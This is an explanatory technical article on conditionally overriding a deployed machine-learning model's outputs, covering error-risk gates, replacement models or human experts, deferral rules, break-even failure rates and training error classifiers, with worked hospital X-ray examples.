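# Conditional override of a deployed model's outputs using estimated error risk

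## Replacing some of a deployed model's outputs

A conditional override corrects a machine-learning model's outputs without changing the model. A second component checks each case and either passes on the model's output or replaces it. The method suits organisations that depend on a model they cannot or do not want to alter, and whose model's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of cases. For example, a diagnostic program might fail on images from one type of scanner, or a content filter might misclassify text in one dialect. If the organisation can roughly identify which outputs are likely to be wrong and has better replacements for them, it can leave the rest unchanged.

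### The parts of an override

Write f for the base model, the deployed model whose outputs the system may replace. For an input x it returns f(x). The replacement, r, supplies a different output r(x), and may be a small model built for the purpose, another large model, a fixed safe action or a person. The gate is the rule that picks between them, so that the combined system h is:

h(x) = r(x) if the gate fires, otherwise f(x).

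In most versions, the gate fires when a score s(x), which estimates how likely f is to be wrong on x, reaches a threshold t. The score usually comes from an error classifier, a second model that predicts whether the base model is wrong. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same parts a baseline policy, a fallback policy and a switching threshold, and describes the whole as a "lightweight wrapper" around an existing decision rule.

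Suppose a hospital has bought a program that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear". The vendor trained it mostly on images from fixed scanners, but the hospital also uses portable machines at the bedside. The base model labels an image from a portable machine "clear". The error classifier takes the image and that label and returns an estimated error risk of 0.40. This is above the hospital's threshold of 0.30, so the gate sends the image to a radiologist, whose reading, r(x), is "pneumonia". The override is a fix if the patient has pneumonia, since it replaces a wrong output with a right one, and a break if the patient is healthy, since it does the reverse. The next image comes from a fixed scanner and scores 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the base model's label goes into the record unchanged.

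The gate can also fire without changing the output, since the radiologist may agree with the model. With more than two labels, an override may replace one wrong answer with another. The switch rate is the share of inputs on which the gate fires. It limits both the good and the harm that overriding can do, because at a switch rate of 10%, at most 10% of outputs can differ from the base model's.

### Why the base model stays unchanged

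Often the user cannot see inside the model. Many companies rent a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that accepts inputs and returns outputs. *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020) considers a rented service that judges the sentiment of a text. The customer sees neither the model's parameters nor its training data, and cannot tell whether one model or several produced the answer. Services also differ in what they return along with the answer. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) takes as its standard case an API that gives a probability for every class but hides the logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, because logits make a model easier to copy. An override can work with even less information. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails (models that screen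 for security risks), the error classifier gets only the input and the guardrail's decision.

The owner of a model cannot always change or retrain it. *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers* (Kauschke and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes models built into hardware and systems that have run for so many decades that the people who knew how to reprogram them have gone. The original training data may also be missing. Even where retraining is possible, it may cost more than the problem justifies. A few hundred newly labelled cases may be enough to show where the old model fails but far too few to train a full replacement. Kauschke and Fürnkranz argue that in this situation a suitable combination of the old model and a small new one should perform better than the new one alone.

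The law also makes medical models harder to update. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, note that medical AI products generally stay locked once they are on the market, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 of them by June 2026. In the United States, a manufacturer must make a further submission for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, according to the National Law Review. In the European Union, an update may trigger a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the legal requirements. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. The EU's AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, according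 to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, but legislators have postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices until August 2028. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's regulator is stricter. An algorithm in clinical use there must give identical results for identical inputs, and a change to the algorithm itself normally goes back for review.

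Regulators have loosened these rules somewhat. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe planned modifications in advance and then make them without a new submission each time. But Freyer and colleagues point out that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee the changes they will need. The rules also still apply to a manufacturer that ships an override inside its device, since the override changes what the device outputs. The manufacturer would probably have to assess whether that change is significant. However, the override preserves the evidence behind the base model on every input where the gate does not trigger it.

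The remaining reason is that people come to rely on how a model behaves. A new version can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. If the old model was right on 80 cases in 100 and the new one is right on 90, but misses 4 of the original 80, accuracy has risen by ten points and the negative flip rate is 5%. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect of replacing one version of a language model with another when grading search results. With one of the two prompts it tested, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the earlier correct assessments, and moving from Gemini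 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost 2.3%.

Users rely on some model behaviors that they have never written down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that a minor update of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. Users can also be strongly attached to a familiar model. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users complained that the successor, GPT-6.2, was inferior.

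### Error risk and the quality of its estimates

Error risk is the probability that the model's output is wrong on inputs similar to the current one. If the hospital checks 200 past images from portable machines and finds the base model wrong on 50, the estimated error risk for that group is 0.25. When some mistakes are more serious than others, expected loss is a better measure. If a missed pneumonia counts as 10 units of loss and a needless second look counts as 1, a 25% chance of each gives expected losses of 2.5 and 0.25 units, respectively.

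One way to define "inputs like this one" is to divide the input space, the set of all inputs the model might receive, into regions. A region is a part of that space that somebody can describe, such as "portable machine, patient over 80". A region where the base model errs often is called an error region. The choice of region matters because the same image may belong both to a group with an error risk of 0.25 (all portable images) and to a smaller one with a risk of 0.40 (portable images of patients over 80).

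A gate raises a false alarm when it fires on a correct output, and it leaves a missed error when it passes a wrong one. Suppose the base model labels 100 of 1,000 images wrongly. If the gate fires on 150 images and 60 of those labels are wrong, it raises 90 false alarms and leaves 40 missed errors. Mena and colleagues also sort outputs by whether their wrapper rejects them and whether the base model was right. A false alarm is not yet a break, because the radiologist who receives the correctly labelled image will usually give it the same label. The hospital then loses only the radiologist's time.

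Lowering the threshold reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, so those counts describe a gate at only one setting. To judge the score itself, researchers commonly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right outputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong output has the higher score in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong output above every right one give 1.

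AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their size. If scores are calibrated, about 30% of the outputs that score 0.3 are wrong. Halving all five scores in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but destroy any calibration they had. Calibration matters when somebody wants to read the score as a probability and weigh it against a potential loss. It matters less when the threshold comes from a calibration set, which, despite its name, is a batch of labelled cases that the builders keep out of all training and use only to set the threshold. Scores in the right order can still work for this purpose even if their scale is wrong.

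### Retraining, averaging, abstention and routing

Retraining is one of several better-known ways to deal with a model's weak spots. It produces a new model, whose answers may differ from the old ones on any input. Developers can reduce negative flips, where the new model is wrong on an input the old one got right, for instance by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, but this does not rule them out. An override keeps the old model's answer wherever the gate does not fire, so no negative flips can occur there.

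Averaging an ensemble blends the outputs of several models on every input. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) comes close to an override. It freezes a closed language model and trains a helper beside it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the products to sum to one. If the closed model gives two candidate words 0.6 and 0.4 and the helper gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, which rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61, so the second word becomes the more likely one. The method uses the helper's probabilities at every token, so no input is guaranteed to keep the closed model's original output.

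An abstaining system gives no output in doubtful cases. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses a single answer model and a veto that can only withhold the model's answer. Mena and colleagues' wrapper also rejects outputs without replacing them. An abstaining system can raise its accuracy on the answers it gives by giving fewer of them, whereas an override must answer every input, and the replacement's mistakes count against it. If a person decides each withheld case, abstention becomes an override with the person as the replacement.

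A router chooses a model before any output exists. In *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026), the router takes the user's instruction and returns the name of one model. An override runs the base model first, so the gate can use f(x) as evidence. For example, for the same portable machine, the label "clear" may be wrong far more often than "pneumonia". The system must therefore run the base model on every input and also run the replacement whenever the gate fires. A cascade has the same structure, with a model that needs less computation answering first and a stronger one taking over on selected inputs. The extra computation is acceptable in a cascade because the strong model runs only occasionally.

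### Hand-written rules and learned gates

Commercial platforms already let users write overrides by hand. Dataiku's *Prediction Overrides*, the documentation for a model-building tool, describes overrides that each consist of a rule and an outcome. The rule is a condition on the row of data, and the outcome is a class to predict or, for a numerical model, a range to which the software clips the prediction. If several rules match, only the first applies. The software keeps the raw prediction next to the final one and records whether they differ, since a matching rule may leave the prediction unchanged.

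Dataiku's *Tutorial* applies overrides to a model that predicts the resale price of used cars. One rule keeps the predicted price of any car in working order between $600 and $40,000. In the test data, 795 cars matched the rule, and the software changed the predictions for 9 of them. In a further batch, it cut a raw prediction of more than $41,000 to $40,000. Somebody decided that the system should not quote a price that high, and the rule enforces this limit without estimating whether the raw prediction was wrong for that car.

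DataRobot's *Set up humility rules* describes triggers that are more closely related to error risk. A rule can fire when the prediction looks uncertain, when a numerical input falls outside a set range, or when an input's category is not on a list. The user chooses whether the system then substitutes a value, returns an error, or only logs the event. Returning an error is a form of abstention and takes priority over any substitution. Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions often accompany mistakes, but each trigger compares one quantity with fixed limits, which a person enters or the software calculates.

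A learned gate is trained on cases where the base model was right or wrong, and can combine many input features to tell them apart. *Interactive graphical user interface with override guidance* (Valsaraj, 2019), a patent, describes a version for forecasting, in which a machine-learning model examines a projected time series and indicates whether it contains a value that needs an override. Such a gate can detect patterns of error that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it needs labelled mistakes to learn from, and its decisions may be hard to interpret. An organisation can also use hand-written rules alongside it, which need no labels and are the right choice for legal or commercial requirements that apply whether or not the model is correct.

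### Origins

Treating a classifier's doubtful cases separately goes back at least to 1970, when Chow analysed the reject option, now usually called abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* recounts that Chow assigned penalties to errors and rejections and looked for the strategy with the lowest expected loss. *Classifier Selection* describes a 1979 system by Dasarathy and Sheela that used a simple linear classifier except in a "conflict domain" of the input space, where a nearest-neighbour method labelled each case by the most similar known examples. In *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*, Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001) trained a referee for each of several classifiers to predict where it was reliable, then used the most reliable classifier for each case. In *Delegating Classifiers*, Ferri, Flach and Hernandez-Orallo had a cautious classifier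 pass its difficult cases to a second one trained on them. Kauschke and Fürnkranz count the referee method among the closest relatives of their own method, patching. The referees only selected among existing classifiers, whereas patching leaves one base model unchanged, learns where it errs and trains new models for those regions. Joshi and colleagues have since treated the choice of when to switch as an optimisation problem, in which the system agrees with the base model as often as possible while keeping the risk of a bad outcome within a set limit. They score each input by how much risk a switch would remove, which can rank inputs quite differently from error risk alone.

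## When an override reduces error

An override reduces error when the replacement is less likely than the base model to be wrong on that case, by a margin large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of switching. Cases that are hard for the base model are often hard for the replacement too, so a high error risk alone doesn't justify switching.

### Comparing two risks

Write e_f(x) for the base model's error risk on inputs like x, and e_r(x) for the replacement's. Let c be the cost of one switch, measured in errors. If a hospital regards 20 extra readings by a radiologist as costing as much as one wrong label, then c = 1/20 = 0.05. Passing the base model's output through has an expected cost of e_f(x), and switching has an expected cost of e_r(x) + c. The choice on one input does not affect the cost of any other, so the total is lowest when the gate takes the cheaper option each time. It should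 therefore override when

e_f(x) − e_r(x) > c.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that this rule is optimal for a cascade of two fixed models. They show that limiting how often the system may call the second model is equivalent to adding a penalty for each call. An organisation that can make at most 150 switches in every 1,000 cases should make them where switching reduces the risk of error most, and should not switch where it doesn't reduce the risk.

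Suppose that 1,000 cases fall into three regions:

| Region | Cases | Base model's errors | Replacement's errors | Reduction in risk from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 (5%) | 96 (12%) | −7 points |
| B | 150 | 45 (30%) | 15 (10%) | +20 points |
| C | 50 | 25 (50%) | 28 (56%) | −6 points |

Never overriding gives 110 errors and always overriding gives 139. Overriding in B and C, where the base model's risk is high, gives 40 + 15 + 28 = 83. The best policy overrides only in B and gives 40 + 15 + 25 = 80. This policy makes 150 switches to avoid 30 errors, so it is worthwhile as long as c is below 0.20.

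No threshold on the base model's error risk can produce the best policy. Region C has the highest risk, so any threshold low enough to include B also includes C. A threshold of 0.40 is worse still, because the gate fires only on C and the system makes 113 errors, three more than with no override. These results already assume that the gate uses the base model's exact error risk, so a more accurate error classifier would not help. The gate also needs information about the replacement's performance.

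Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong decision about whether to override adds error equal to the gap between the two sides of the rule. Overriding in C by mistake adds only 3 errors, whereas failing to override in B adds 30. A gate based on error risk alone can therefore still capture most of the benefit, as the policy that overrides in both B and C does here.

### Abstention and unequal costs

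If withholding an answer incurs the same loss a for every input, the rule becomes to withhold the answer when e_f(x) > a. This is Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, its error risk is one minus the probability of the class it chose, so it should abstain when that probability falls below 1 − a. With two classes, the chosen class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the classifier should never abstain if abstaining incurs more than half the loss of an error.

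At a = 0.25, Chow's rule withholds answers in both B and C. The total cost is 40 errors plus 200 abstentions at 0.25 each, or 90, compared with 110 for answering everything. Abstaining in C is correct, although overriding there is not, because the cost of abstaining does not rise with difficulty. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that the same rule is optimal for a replacement that is always right and has a fixed cost per call. Using error risk alone is therefore safe if the replacement is nearly perfect, which most are not.

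Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Another reason for separate thresholds is that some errors do more harm than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, even if it means acting on a less probable class. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. For an override, this means replacing the two error probabilities with expected losses. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, use this form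 of the rule for a fixed base model, switching when its expected loss exceeds the replacement's by at least c.

In the hospital example, a missed pneumonia has a loss of 10 units and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If a radiologist's reading has an expected loss of 0.2 units and takes time worth 0.3, the total expected loss from switching is 0.5. The base model labels one image "clear" with an 8% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of 0.8, and another "pneumonia" with a 40% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of 0.4. The gate should send the first image to the radiologist and keep the model's label for the second, although the second label is five times as likely to be wrong. It should override a "clear" label when the error risk is above 5%, and a "pneumonia" label when the risk is above 50%.

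*Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar pair of thresholds for a small model on a device that can send cases to a larger remote one. Let q be the small model's calibrated probability that an event, such as a tumour, is present. With costs of 1 for a missed event, 0.7 for a false alarm and 0.3 for sending a case, sending has the lowest expected cost when q is between 0.30 and about 0.57. Below that range, answering "no" has an expected cost of less than 0.3, and above it, answering "yes" does. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the range is symmetrical around 0.5 and the result is Chow's rule. The derivation treats the remote model's answer as the truth. If the remote model also makes mistakes, their expected cost adds to the 0.3 and the range becomes narrower.

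### When the base model's confidence is enough

Many cascades switch whenever the first model's confidence is low, regardless of the second model's errors. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain why this often works. Confidence is sufficient if it ranks inputs in the same order as the difference in risk, which happens when the second model's error risk is roughly constant. If the replacement in the example had a 10% error rate in every region, switching would raise the risk by 5 points in A and reduce it by 20 in B and 40 in C. Region C would then have both the highest error risk and the largest benefit, and a single threshold on error risk would give the best policy.

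The study identifies three situations in which confidence fails:

- The second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model recognised all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the second had seen every dog image but few others. A gate based on the first model's confidence sent it non-dog images that it handled badly. When the second model had trained on the full range of images, taking its confidence into account made little difference.
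- Some labels are random. Both models then perform at chance on the affected classes, so the first model's low confidence leads to calls that achieve nothing.
- The data change after training. In a test where some classes had 500 training images each and others only 50, the larger model coped better with the rare classes, and a gate that learned this did better than one based on confidence.

One way to decide whether to override is to run both models and compare their confidence. This doesn't suit a cascade, which is meant to avoid running the second model. It may be acceptable in an override if the replacement is a small patch and the two confidence scores are comparable. Otherwise, the gate has to predict the benefit of switching before the replacement runs.

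Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to do this from the first model's class probabilities. They run both models on a labelled validation set and try three training targets. Diff-01 is 1 if only the second model is right (a fix), −1 if only the first is right (a break), and 0 otherwise. Its average for inputs like x equals e_f(x) − e_r(x). Diff-Prob is the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the true class, so it also distinguishes a narrow mistake from a confident one. MaxProb is the second model's highest class probability. The gate predicts it and subtracts the first model's confidence.

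These targets helped in all three problem situations. But if nothing in the first model's output indicates where the second will fail, the network can only predict an average, and the gate goes back to using confidence. The network can also overfit, learning chance patterns in the validation set. Even a Diff-01 network with two small hidden layers overfit when the second model had seen 8% of the non-dog images, which made the second model's advantage harder to predict.

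Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, carries the question over to cascades of language models. For two models, Bouchard compares switching the lowest-scoring cases with switching the same number at random. Averaged over all switch rates, the gain in accuracy is

a_f(1 − a_f)(AUROC_f − ½) − a_r(1 − a_r)(AUROC_r − ½).

a_f and a_r are the accuracies of the base model and the replacement. AUROC_f and AUROC_r measure how well the same confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones for each model. Suppose the accuracies are 0.70 and 0.85 and AUROC_f is 0.80. If AUROC_r is 0.60, the average gain is about 5.0 percentage points. If AUROC_r is 0.90, the gain falls to 1.2 points, even though the score is just as good at identifying the base model's errors, because it mostly measures difficulty that both models share, as in region C.

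Bouchard tested this with simulated scores, holding AUROC_f at 0.9 while making the scores depend more on shared difficulty. The gain over random switching fell on all five benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 4.5 points to 1.4. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it fell from 3.2 points to −1.8, which is worse than switching at random.

With real scores, the advantage of training on the benefit of switching was uneven. Bouchard trained one gate to predict whether the current model was right and another to predict the benefit of switching (Diff-01), both from embeddings (numerical summaries) of the prompt and response. The Diff-01 gate gained more on four of the five benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it raised accuracy over the best affordable single model by 7.32 points, compared with 4.65 for the other gate. But on MMLU and SimpleQA,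 both gates did worse than the best untrained score, which uses only the probabilities of the generated tokens. *JevCascade* (2026) found that a confidence gate did not beat random routing on every dataset, and recommends validating the gate for each model and dataset. An untrained confidence score is therefore a reasonable starting point, but developers should compare it with random switching and with a gate trained on the benefit of switching.

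### When the replacement is a person

Learning to defer is the study of systems that pass some decisions to an expert, usually a person. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits its first formulation to Madras and colleagues. One-stage methods train the predictor together with the gate, which decides when to defer. Overriding a deployed model requires a two-stage method, which keeps the predictor fixed and trains only the gate.

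The standard rule, from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that this rule is theirs with c = 0. The second term, e_r(x), is now a person's error risk. A person may have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, and so can outperform even the best possible classifier of the image.

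Estimating that term is expensive because it requires the expert's answers on many kinds of cases. An overall error rate is not enough. In the three-region example, the replacement is wrong 13.9% of the time and the base model 11%, yet the replacement is much better in region B. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* focuses on the cost of consulting experts during training.

People's error rates also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The false-alarm rate therefore rose from about 17% to 28%. If a base model raised false alarms on 22% of similar healthy patients, handing those cases to the radiologists would reduce false alarms early in the morning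 and increase them late in the morning.

Mou and colleagues model the expert's error risk as changing over time. Their gate keeps a running record of whether the expert was right on recent cases, and updates it only when the system defers, because the expert gives no answer otherwise. On photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than gates that ignored time. The experts were simulated, although some followed the accuracy curves of real annotators, so it is unclear how much a working hospital would gain.

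*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the comparison to several experts. It derives a rule that defers to the expert most likely to be right on the case, but only if that expert is more likely to be right than the model. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system also chooses what extra information to obtain for the expert. It picks the pairing of expert and information with the lowest expected loss plus fees. Soen and colleagues consider one model and one expert but learn the gate differently. They reweight the data once towards cases where the model does well and once towards cases where the expert does well, then defer where the expert's weighting is high relative to the model's. Their gates performed about as well as existing ones and coped better with corrupted data, and users can change how often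 the gate defers without retraining.

### Fixes, breaks and the break-even failure rate

An organisation may not have separate risk estimates for each input. It can still judge an override as a whole by counting fixes and breaks. Let p be the share of cases that the base model gets wrong. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the override makes right, and d the disruption rate, the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. Fixes are then pr of all cases and breaks are (1 − p)d, so the change in accuracy is

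gain = pr − (1 − p)d.

The gain is positive when pr > (1 − p)d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, or

p > d/(r + d).

The next table applies this to the three regions, assuming the override switches every case. The numbers of fixes and breaks are one possible split that matches the earlier error counts.

| Region | Fixes | Breaks | p | r | d | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
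| A | 28 | 84 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| B | 36 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| All | 71 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Only B is above its break-even point. In C, the override still increases error, even though the base model fails ten times as often as in A. An error classifier helps by selecting cases with a higher p, but those cases may also have a lower r and a higher d.

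The condition becomes harder to meet as the base model improves. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the recovery rate must exceed three times the disruption rate when the base model is 75% accurate, and 19 times when it is 95% accurate. At 95%, even an override that corrects every error lowers accuracy if it makes more than 1 in 19 correct outputs wrong.

Breaks may also matter more than fixes, for instance because users relied on the correct answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives each break a weight λ relative to a fix and subtracts a penalty for computation. Without that penalty, the break-even point becomes λd/(r + λd). In B, counting each break twice (λ = 2) raises the break-even point from 0.07 to 0.125, still well below the actual failure rate of 0.30.

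Zhang's experiments, in which language models revise their own answers, also show why evaluations should compare a gate with both never switching and always switching. On a reading test, always accepting the revision lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a learned gate raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning test, always accepting the revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang points out that predicting whether an answer is wrong differs from predicting whether a revision will help, since an uncertain answer may still be wrong after a second attempt.

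The formula for the gain is true of any set of results by definition. Calculating p, r and d from a finished trial and checking that the formula gives the right gain therefore confirms only the arithmetic. The formula becomes a prediction when r and d come from earlier cases and the gain comes from new ones.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, propose estimating r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their pilot with an AI agent, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed on about 89% of tasks, so they predicted a gain, and the full test showed a small gain. But a single run of 50 tasks at that failure rate contains only five or six successes, and the estimate of d depends entirely on those. They also warn that estimates from one kind of task may not apply to another.

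Reitich tested how well such estimates carry over to new problems, using arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. One language model solved each problem again after seeing another model's worked solution. Rates from two sets of problems predicted accuracy on a third set with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the third set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Estimating the rates separately for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

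In the three-region example, applying the overall rates of 0.65 and 0.11 to a batch made up entirely of region C predicts a gain of about 27 points, when the true result is a loss of 6. But estimating the rates separately leaves fewer cases for each region. In C, the override produced 10 breaks and 7 fixes, a split that could easily arise by chance even if the override made no difference on average. The split in B, 36 fixes to 6 breaks, is much stronger evidence of an effect.

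Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, estimate how many cases a builder needs to know whether a gate helps or harms. They consider a gate that sends the lowest-scoring share q of inputs to a fallback. If a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, this pays when the share of wrong answers among those inputs exceeds the fallback's expected loss. Let α be the score's AUROC, β its margin above the break-even value, and δ the acceptable chance of getting the sign of the gain wrong. Assuming that the share of wrong answers among the selected inputs clears break-even by at least β, the number of cases needed is roughly

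n = 2α(1 − α) ln(2/δ) / (qβ²).

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases required. With α = 0.75, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.20 requires about 115 cases and a margin of 0.05 requires about 1,840.

On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues had 203 of the roughly 1,900 cases they needed. A gate that decided input by input had a slightly higher average loss than applying the best single action to every case (0.755 against 0.752). A simpler rule, which divided the inputs into a few groups and chose one action for each group, reduced the loss to 0.720. On HallusionBench, a test of image understanding, they had 920 cases and needed only 23, and the input-by-input gate did best.

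## Training a classifier to predict the model's errors

The override rules assume that the base model's error risk, e_f(x), is known. In practice, it has to be estimated for new inputs before their correct answers are known, usually by training an error classifier on past cases with known answers.

### From labelled cases to a probability of error

Suppose the hospital has 4,000 radiologist-labelled chest X-rays that the vendor did not use for training. It runs the base model on all of them and compares each output with the radiologists' label. It gives every case a new label z, which is 1 if the base model was wrong and 0 if it was right. Images that the base model correctly labelled "pneumonia" get 0, as do those it correctly labelled "clear", because the new task is to recognise mistakes rather than disease. If the base model errs on 5% of cases, 200 images get a 1 and 3,800 get a 0.

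The hospital then chooses the features that the error classifier will use and trains an ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression, a set of decision trees or a small neural network, to predict z. If s is the estimated probability of error, training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

−z log s − (1 − z) log(1 − s).

For a wrong output, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

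Correct outputs dominate the total loss when errors are rare, so some developers give errors more weight. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss on errors by log(1 + number right/number wrong), which is about 3 for a base model that errs on 5% of cases. The extra weight makes the scores too high to use as probabilities. A true risk of p tends to produce a score of wp/(wp + 1 − p), where w is the weight, so a risk of 5% appears as about 14% when w is 3.

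The last step is therefore to calibrate the scores, unless the threshold will come directly from a calibration set. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, using labelled cases held out from training. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) instead encourages calibration during training by adding the squared difference between s and z to the loss.

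Each step needs its own data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divides CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, into six parts. The base model trains on 45,000 images, and another 2,000 are used to choose which version to keep. Of three batches of 1,000, the first supplies typical hidden activations for each class, the second trains the error classifier, and the third sets the threshold. The remaining 10,000 are for testing. The base model was 92.9% accurate, so it misclassified only 76 of the 1,000 images used to train the error classifier.

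### Choosing the inputs

The choice of features depends partly on what the base model's owner makes available.

| Input | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | The probability of the chosen class | Gives equally confident outputs the same score |
| Whole probability vector | The probability of every class | Adds nothing to the label and top probability when there are only two classes |
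| Original features and the predicted label | The label only | The error classifier must learn from scratch which inputs are difficult |
| Hidden activations | The model's internals, or an API that returns them | Thousands of numbers per case make overfitting easy |

The standard baseline for error risk is one minus the top class probability, which needs no training. The whole probability vector can also show which classes the model is confusing. Suppose one output gives 0.55 to "cat" and 0.44 to "dog", while another gives 0.55 to "cat" and spreads the other 0.45 evenly over nine classes. Both have the same top probability, but the first may be much more likely to be wrong. In Gogulapati's test, 133 of the 708 errors were dogs labelled as cats or cats labelled as dogs.

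An error classifier can also work from the original input alone. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) trains a second image network this way, so it can predict errors without running the base model. The paper reports small gains over the top class probability, but some of its figures are impossible. Its CIFAR-10 base model classifies 64.08% of images correctly, so even with a perfect ranking, accuracy on the 70% of images ranked least likely to be errors could be at most 91.5%. The paper reports 92.54% for a combination of its score and the top class probability.

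An error classifier can miss a lot of information if it isn't given the base model's answer. Lafon and colleagues built an error classifier for CLIP, which labels images by matching them to text. On ImageNet, a version that used only CLIP's numerical summary of the image had an AUROC of 0.787, lower than the 0.808 from using CLIP's top class probability to predict errors. Adding a summary of the predicted label raised the classifier's AUROC to 0.888, and adding information about the other possible labels raised it to 0.895.

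### Risk Advisor and RED

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) describes Risk Advisor, which works with any classifier and uses only the classifier's training data and predictions. Risk Advisor trains ten sets of boosted trees, each from a different random seed. Within a set, each new tree corrects the mistakes of the earlier ones. Each set estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong.

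Risk Advisor uses agreement among the ten estimates of error probability to distinguish between causes of error. If all ten are 0.5, they agree, but the outcome is uncertain, which suggests noisy data. If five are 0 (no error) and five are 1 (certain error), the average is still 0.5, but the estimates conflict, which suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Risk Advisor measures this disagreement by calculating the entropy of the average estimate and subtracting the average entropy of the ten separate estimates. Entropy is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for a certain outcome, so the result is 0 in the first case and 1 bit in the second. A high average probability of error indicates a third cause, a base model too simple for the task.

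These causes of error call for different remedies. More training data can help with unfamiliar inputs, and a more flexible model can help with systematic mistakes, but neither removes noise. Lahoti and colleagues demonstrated this separation of causes only on artificial data, where they knew the cause of each error. In one test, they fitted a straight-line classifier to two concentric circles, and in another they added a cluster of test points that was missing from the training data.

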